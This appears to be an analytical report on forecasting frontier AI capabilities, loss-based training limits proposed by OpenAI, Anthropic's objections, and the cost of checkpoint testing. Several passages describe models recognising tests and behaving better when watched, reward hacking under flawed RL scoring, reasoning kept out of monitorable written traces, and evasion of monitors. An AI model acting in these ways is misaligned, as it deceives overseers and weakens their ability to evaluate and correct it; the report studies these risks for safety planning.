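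The wall did not appear, at least at OpenAI, where Cotra and Denain found that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026. The criticism of the rules has still become stronger, because developers now get more ability from the same compute. Most of the 2026 Claude models stayed below 10^26 FLOP, and Kaplan expects that a developer could remain at the frontier without any single run above that level. Since June 2026 Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold to 10^25 FLOP. That would cover more models, but the rules would still sort them by compute, which predicts their abilities less and less well.

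### The cost of being too late or too early

Suppose a company will need stronger safeguards once models can complete tasks that take a person 32 hours, and the best current model has a time horizon of one hour. Reaching 32 hours takes five doublings, which is 35 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, as METR estimated in early 2025, and 18 months if it doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimated in November 2026.

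If the safeguards take a year to build, a company that trusts the slower trend starts work in month 23. If the faster trend turns out to be right, the ability arrives five months before work starts, and the safeguards are 17 months late. If the company trusts the faster trend and the slower one turns out to be right, the safeguards are ready 17 months early. In the meantime, the company pays for monitoring it doesn't yet need, refuses some legitimate requests, and may hold back a useful model.

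These errors are rarely equally costly. Let c be the cost of each month that the safeguards are ready too early and h the cost of each month that they are late. The expected cost is lowest if the company aims for the date t at which

P(the ability has arrived by t) = c / (c + h)

If a month's delay in safeguards is 19 times as bad as a month of unnecessary safeguards, the company should accept a 5% chance that the ability arrives before its safeguards are ready. If forecasters think the ability will most likely arrive in 24 months, and their uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of eight months, the safeguards should be ready in about 11 months. Planners therefore need to know how likely a much earlier arrival is, and Google DeepMind's professional forecasters gave a median date. A few past forecasts aren't enough to check whether such small probabilities were well judged.

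The formula assumes that costs rise steadily with time. A catastrophic misuse in the first week would break that assumption, so the possibility of one is a reason to prepare even earlier. Pessimistic forecasts can also do harm, however. In the biology trial, experts expected 27% of novices with AI models to complete the core tasks, and about 5% did. A company that repeatedly restricts its models because of forecasts like this will find it harder to persuade its customers and staff that the next restriction is needed. In cybersecurity, the UK institute's trends underestimated what models would be able to do.

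### OpenAI's proposal for limits based on loss

Many safety plans rely on tests of a finished model. In his November 2026 essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed a limit that developers could apply much earlier. He wants them to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior, such as a replacement for monitoring a model's written reasoning. They would then set the next limit.

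The urgency comes from the prediction that further transformative abilities will appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki also expects models to become more aware of being tested, and the main current methods for checking their alignment (whether they reliably do what their developers intend) to work less well.

Loss has several advantages as the basis for a limit. It sums up broad ability in one number, does not reach a maximum score as benchmarks do, and might give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Its most useful advantage for a safety plan is that developers can forecast it fairly well before training, so a company could avoid starting a run that would break the limit.

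It is much harder to forecast when the limit would start to matter. 机器之心 gives the loss of OpenAI's unreleased November model as 0.732. At the 2026 rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four months. At the rate before 2026, it would reach 0.70 in about a year and a half and 0.68 in almost two and a half years. Depending on the rate, researchers might have until spring 2027 or until 2029 to find better ways to monitor models.

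Pachocki acknowledged four problems, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list as follows:

- Losses are difficult to compare between companies.
- A given loss does not correspond to any test result that a company could act on.
- The measure leaves out progress made outside pretraining.
- Nobody knows the floor.

The first problem looks the easiest to solve. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token. A shared limit on loss per token would therefore stop an Anthropic model before an equally good OpenAI model. Measuring loss per character would correct for this, and OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment was not hard. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting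 group, think a third party could easily build a shared test set. It would have to stay secret, because a model trained on it would get a misleadingly low loss.

Verification is a bigger gap. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that neither Pachocki's essay nor a later one by OpenAI's leaders provides for outside checks. A company would show that it had kept its promise by reporting its model's loss on its own private code.

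### Anthropic's objections

In a reply on 4 December, Kaplan praised OpenAI for publishing its losses and called loss an excellent research tool, but gave three reasons not to rely on it as a limit.

The first is that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. Suppose developers had agreed not to train any model with a loss below 0.89 on OpenAI's scale. The limit would have blocked GPT-4.5, with a loss of 0.876, and allowed o3, with a loss of 0.902. Yet o3 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 on Anthropic's ability index. A rule that only required extra safety tests below 0.89 would also have exempted o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most.

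Progress under such a limit could still be rapid. Ivanov calculates that capping the loss would at most halve the speed of progress if the results from open models apply to the leading companies. Ivanov doubts those results would apply under a cap, because developers would then have to put all their effort into post-training and other methods. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build smarter systems despite the cap.

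Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily make their pretraining losses look worse. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add another training objective, or test the model on text in a different format from what it has learned. These changes wouldn't necessarily weaken the model after reinforcement learning, and customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. But a company could lower its score on an ability index only by damaging its product or lying about the result.

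In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite on any text containing a Z, but the model could still be extremely capable. Auditors would quickly notice that trick. They would have more trouble judging a change to the tokenizer or training objective, because a company might have good reasons for it. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate manipulation would be easy, but thinks most other measures are even easier to manipulate.

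The third objection is that a cap on pretraining would encourage companies to train smaller pretrained models much harder with reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that this "may be a more dangerous path". Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, each with tasks and a way of scoring them. If the scoring is flawed, intense training can teach a model to raise its score instead of doing the task.

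As evidence, Kaplan published results from automated alignment audits of four models that were post-trained at about the same time. Lower scores mean less misaligned behavior.

| Model, from the weakest pretrained base to the strongest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan calls this preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognize a test, which may partly explain why it behaved better. The comparison also doesn't test the objection directly. A better experiment would compare two models of equal final ability, one with more pretraining and the other with more reinforcement learning. And a stronger model that misbehaves slightly less often may still do more damage each time.

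OpenAI worries more about the opposite risk, that better pretrained models will do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors can't read it. Kaplan concedes there is evidence for this. OpenAI found that its models can do a wider range of tasks without written reasoning as the loss falls, and that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less readable. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors will improve too. That may be right, but the published evidence doesn't yet show which of the two risks is larger.

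### Anthropic's alternative

Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: a score for ability after post-training, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index; direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring; and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, with access similar to employees', and check models that the public can't see. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI has also committed to admitting such evaluators, which would partly fill the gap in its own proposal.

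These measures become available at different times:

| Measure | When the developer has it | Main weakness as a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Misses better methods |
| Pretraining loss | As a forecast before training, as a measurement after pretraining | Misses post-training |
| Ability index | After post-training | The model already exists |
| Tests of evading monitors | After post-training | The model may recognize the test |

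Anthropic's alternative measures what people worry about, but removes most of the advance notice. To stay below a ceiling on the index, a company has to forecast the finished model's score before training it, including the gain from post-training, and such forecasts have a much weaker record than forecasts of loss. The company would also need a wide margin. Anthropic's November internal model scored 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, its best released model, so a company that had stopped a few points below a ceiling could easily pass it with the next model.

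Another problem with any limit on finished models is that researchers can keep finding better training methods while it holds, as Lorica also notes. Larsen and colleagues call this accumulated, unused progress an overhang. A rival could steal it, or the company could use it all at once when the limit ends and quickly return to near the old trend. Larsen and colleagues expect a cap on loss to build up slightly less overhang than a cap on general ability, because it would still let companies use their post-training improvements.

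Larsen and colleagues support OpenAI's proposal anyway, provided that a reasonable third party judges whether companies comply. They think companies could fix its flaws over time and would benefit from having any working standard. They would prefer a standard that also restricted research on better training methods. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, would rather cap the compute that companies use or make them wait before using new models.

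### Two decisions to slow down

In September 2026 OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, wrote on 30 November that the pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", according to The Rupture Brief.

A pause in evaluation also makes safety planning harder, because the company must rely on forecasts and old results until testing resumes. Outsiders can't tell whether the pause prevented any harm, since they don't know what the models would have done without it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

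In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. No particular incident prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

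The six-week delay will probably postpone dangerous capabilities by less than six weeks, because Anthropic can keep improving its methods in the meantime and then apply them to the delayed model. But if the company uses the delay to make its models much harder to steal, the benefit could be greater than that of the postponement alone.

Anthropic appears to consider one-off delays insufficient. It wrote in an October roadmap that rules against releasing dangerous models may need to be paired with measures on the pace of research. It plans to publish a policy framework on that pace by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026), around the time the delayed training run is due to begin.

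## The cost of forecasting and of testing

A developer can spend money on small training runs to forecast a model's abilities, or on testing the model itself during or after training. A good forecast makes many tests unnecessary, because a developer confident that its model will stay far below a danger level can test once at the end to confirm it. With a poor forecast, the developer has to test earlier and more often, and many of those tests will find nothing.

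### What experiments cost

AI companies spend far more on research and experiments than on the training runs that produce their released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public.

| Company | Period | Spending on research and training compute | Share spent on final training runs |
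|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Only part of the rest went to forecasting, because the companies also paid for synthetic data, basic research and models they never released. The shares measure spending, not computing operations, and processors sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

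The OpenAI figure depends mostly on GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 processors for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per processor-hour. The highest values in all three ranges give about $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of the total, so the conclusion holds even if the estimate is far off. Lourie and colleagues cite Denain and Wu, and a 2025 study of training costs by Cottier and colleagues, to support the claim that experiments account for most of the cost of developing a model.

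A single model ladder takes relatively little compute. Ai2's used 1.3% of the compute of its 13-billion-parameter target. But each new recipe needs a new ladder, so comparing 20 recipes this way would take about a quarter of the target's compute. Thorough tuning adds more, since Lourie and colleagues needed 256 settings per model size for an accurate scaling law.

Using very small models limits the compute that forecasting requires. When Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put the normalization layers, they trained 1,535 models of 4 to 134 million parameters. By their own conversion, this took about as much compute as 4.6 runs with a billion parameters. They also worked out how to divide a fixed compute budget among model sizes. Errors at middle sizes barely affect the extrapolated prediction, so a developer can tune less there and train many models at the smallest size, where each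 run takes little compute. They have not yet tried this plan.

### Choosing the better of two datasets

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often small training runs lead to the right choice of training data. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets, with three random seeds. The experiments took about 820,000 hours on H100 processors, which would cost roughly $2 million at $2.50 an hour. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that produced better small models also produced better billion-parameter models, as measured by the average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

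Comparing two datasets using models with 150 million parameters identified the better one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Every model was trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so compute grows roughly with the square of model size, and training one of these small models takes about 2% of the compute needed for a billion-parameter model. Testing all 25 datasets at the small size therefore takes more than half the compute of one billion-parameter run.

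Choosing between datasets took much less compute when Magnusson and colleagues measured the probability that the small model gave to the correct answer, instead of counting right answers. On MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two coding benchmarks, this measure picked the better dataset more than 80% of the time with 0.01% of the target model's compute, about what a 10-million-parameter model needs. It did not help on two mathematics benchmarks, where the choice stayed close to chance. Counting right answers tended to work better once the small models had more than a tenth of the target's compute.

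Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to results from several model sizes, and none led to more correct choices between datasets than ranking models of one size with the same compute. A ranking at one size can't show that one dataset will overtake another at a larger size, but apparently either this happened too rarely or the fitted curves were too noisy for extrapolation to help.

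Ranking two options, as Meta did when it chose a data mixture, is easier than predicting a score because an error shared by both forecasts doesn't change their order. Suppose a developer forecasts scores of 45% and 48% for two datasets, and the large models score 55% and 58%. Both forecasts are 10 points too low, but the developer picks the better dataset. If each forecast also has an independent error of about 3 points, the order will be right about 76% of the time.

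The full shared error matters when a forecast is compared with a danger threshold. A developer with a threshold of 50% would have chosen the right dataset here but misjudged whether the model was safe. Success at comparing recipes is therefore weak evidence that a company can forecast dangerous capabilities, and *DataDecide* covers only models of up to a billion parameters.

### Benchmarks that are informative at small scale

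*Signal and Noise*, by Heineman and colleagues at Ai2, offers a low-compute way to identify benchmarks worth using in small runs. The signal is the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of models trained with similar compute. The noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints. Dividing both by the average score makes benchmarks with different scales comparable.

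For example, if 25 small models score between 30% and 36% on a benchmark and a typical model's score fluctuates by 2 points, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 3. If the models score between 50% and 53% on a second benchmark but a typical score fluctuates by only 0.1 points, the ratio is about 30. The second benchmark is more useful for choosing between models, even though its scores are closer together.

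Across benchmarks, the ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with how often small models ranked datasets correctly. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted this well. Measuring the noise requires no extra training, and the noise closely tracked the variation between runs with different random seeds, which would be much more expensive to measure.

Heineman and colleagues tested three ways to raise the ratio:

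- They kept only the subjects within a benchmark that had the highest ratios. Sixteen of MMLU's 57 subjects ranked datasets correctly 2.6 points more often than the full test did.
- They averaged each model's score over its last few checkpoints. This raised ranking accuracy on the 30-benchmark average by 2.4 points, and reduced forecast errors on 20 of the 30 benchmarks.
- They replaced the score with the task loss used in two-step forecasts. This improved rankings on 90% of the benchmarks and forecasts on 73%.

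The table shows the effect of the third change. The rankings use 150-million-parameter models to predict the order of billion-parameter ones. The forecasts use a ladder to predict OLMo 2 13B, and the table gives their errors as percentages of the true value.

| Benchmark | Correct rankings, score | Correct rankings, loss | Forecast error, score | Forecast error, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 46.0% | 76.7% | 38.6% | 5.9% |
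| Minerva MATH (mathematics) | 51.0% | 90.0% | 11.9% | 1.9% |
| MBPP (programming) | 68.3% | 95.3% | 23.6% | 1.0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.3% | 95.7% | 9.2% | 7.9% |
| MMLU (exams) | 89.0% | 92.0% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| SQuAD (reading) | 59.7% | 61.7% | 7.6% | 27.8% |

These gains are less useful than they look, because a ranking is judged correct using the same measure for the small and the large models. The loss columns therefore show how well small models predict the large models' loss on the answers, not their scores. This probably explains why mathematics looks predictable here, while Magnusson and colleagues found it close to chance when they predicted scores. They too got above 80% when they predicted the probability of the correct answer. A developer who needs the large model's score still has to add the second step of a two-step forecast.

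### What tests cost

Evaluators can test short answers with much less compute by leaving out most of the questions. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that researchers have cut the compute for one large set of such tests by a factor of 100 to 200 with almost no change in the ranking of models. For agents, the best reduction is only a factor of 2 to 3.5, because every task is a long attempt with its own random variation. The table gives Hugging Face's cost estimates for running one agent through a whole benchmark once.

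| Benchmark | What the agent does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes 50 software problems | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | Answers questions that require tools and several steps | $8 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | Enters 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Replicates 20 research papers | About $9,500 |

The wide ranges come from the choice of model, scaffold and token limit. Paying more does not reliably give a better result. On GAIA, one agent cost $2,828 and got 28.5% right, while another cost $1,686 and got 57.6%. A safety team that tested only the first setup could badly underestimate what is possible, so it has to pay to test several.

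Single runs of nine models on nine agent benchmarks cost one leaderboard about $40,000, and eight runs of each would cost about $320,000. The extra runs can change the conclusion. On a customer-service benchmark, performance can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent has to succeed eight times in a row. For a dangerous ability, the chance of succeeding at least once often matters, because an attacker may need only one success. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 57% chance of at least one success in eight.

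These sums are small for a company that spends $100 million on a training run, but can be too much for a university or government institute. Outside evaluators are therefore likely to run fewer repetitions than the developers whose claims they are checking.

### Why long tasks are harder to measure

People are often the more expensive part of a test. METR's RE-Bench compares agents with human experts on seven research engineering tasks, each with an eight-hour limit. Hugging Face estimates that one pass by an agent costs $140 to $840 in processor time. The human experts made 71 attempts, which took up to 568 hours. Assuming a rate of $100 an hour, their work would cost up to about $57,000.

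Experiments that measure how much a model helps people cost even more per model, because each new model needs new participants. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by METR, randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a training script. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. This measurement is much closer to the information needed for a safety plan than a benchmark score is, but the study covered only one task.

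Long tasks make both problems worse. METR (2026) explained in its February progress report that the tasks behind its original time horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less, so it had to build longer ones. If three people each attempt a 32-hour task, one data point takes 96 hours of expert time, and 20 such tasks take about a year of full-time work. At the recent pace, the length of the tasks that models can just manage grows tenfold in a year, and so does the human time needed to measure each one.

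Evaluators save money by estimating how long tasks take people instead of measuring it, but this makes the results less certain. Cotra cited this and a shortage of very long tasks as reasons not to take Claude Opus 4.6's estimated 12-hour time horizon literally. ErnestScribbler found that METR's time horizons rise by 28% to 47% when the analysis includes people's failed attempts, which the standard method leaves out.

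The title of METR's November 2026 report, by Kinniment and colleagues, describes AI abilities as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but judging these designs requires people with the right expertise, who would have to repeat the work for every new model.

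Showing that a model almost always or almost never succeeds takes many attempts too. A tester who wants 95% confidence that a model fails less than 1% of the time needs about 300 attempts without a failure. METR does not report a time horizon at 99% reliability, partly because doing so would require many more tasks.

### When to test a partly trained model

Suppose a company considers a model dangerous if it solves at least 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and its next model is forecast to solve 35%. How much testing the company should pay for depends on how wrong the forecast is likely to be. The calculation below assumes that the model's actual score follows a bell curve centered on the forecast, with the typical forecast error as its standard deviation.

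The cost figures are invented. Testing checkpoints during training costs $400,000, including an allowance for false alarms. If the company learns only after training that the model is over the threshold, it loses $20 million while the finished model sits unused and engineers build safeguards. The checkpoint tests catch 80% of crossings early enough to avoid that loss, so their expected value is $16 million (0.8 × $20 million) times the chance of a crossing.

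| Typical forecast error | Chance of crossing 50% | Expected saving from checkpoint tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1 in 3.5 million | $5 |
| 5 points | 0.13% | $22,000 |
| 7.5 points | 2.3% | $364,000 |
| 10 points | 6.7% | $1.07 million |
| 15 points | 15.9% | $2.54 million |

Checkpoint tests pay for themselves once the chance of crossing exceeds 2.5%, which corresponds to a typical forecast error of about 7.7 points. If the typical error is 3 points, the company can wait and test the finished model, but if it is 15 points, the tests are worth more than six times their price, even though the forecast is still 35%.

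The figure of one in 3.5 million is far too low, because forecasts sometimes fail badly for reasons that a bell curve doesn't account for, such as a new training method. If one forecast in 50 has a 15-point error, the chance of crossing is about 0.3%, still too low to justify the tests. The tests become worthwhile if about one forecast in six is that bad. Ai2's ladder missed by 8 points or more on two of eight benchmarks, so a company shouldn't assume a 3-point error unless its past forecasts on similar tasks have been that accurate.

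Whether testing is worth its cost depends as much on the stakes as on the forecast's error. If crossing the threshold unnoticed would cost $2 billion, even a 0.025% chance of that justifies the cost of the tests. That chance corresponds to a typical forecast error of about 4.3 points.

The company could also spend money on a better forecast. With a 15-point error, it expects to pay $400,000 for tests and to lose about $630,000 from crossings the tests miss. Even a perfect forecast, made early enough to prepare safeguards, would therefore save it at most about $1 million. For a $100 million training run, a second ladder of small runs at 1.3% of the compute would cost $1.3 million, so testing is the better use of the money. If a late discovery cost $200 million instead, a perfect forecast would be worth almost $7 million, and further small runs might be worthwhile.

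Checkpoint tests also improve the forecast as training proceeds. Suppose the first test cuts the typical error to 7.5 points. If the forecast stays at 35%, the chance of crossing the threshold drops to 2.3%, and the company can wait until the end of training to test again. If the forecast rises to 45%, the chance is 25%, and the company should start building safeguards while the model is still training. Later tests predict the finished model's performance more accurately but leave less time to act. If safeguards take three months to build and the run takes four, a warning in the last month comes too late to avoid a delay.

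The first test has to be large enough to be informative. If a model's true success rate is 35%, its score will typically be off by almost 7 percentage points on a test of 50 tasks, and by a little over 3 on a test of 200. Running the same 50 tasks repeatedly removes only the error due to luck within each task, not the error due to which tasks the company chose.

A pretrained checkpoint also lacks the gains from post-training. The company can give each checkpoint a short round of post-training before testing it, at extra cost, or lower its alarm level to allow for the missing gains. If it does neither, the tests can miss a dangerous model no matter how often the company runs them.
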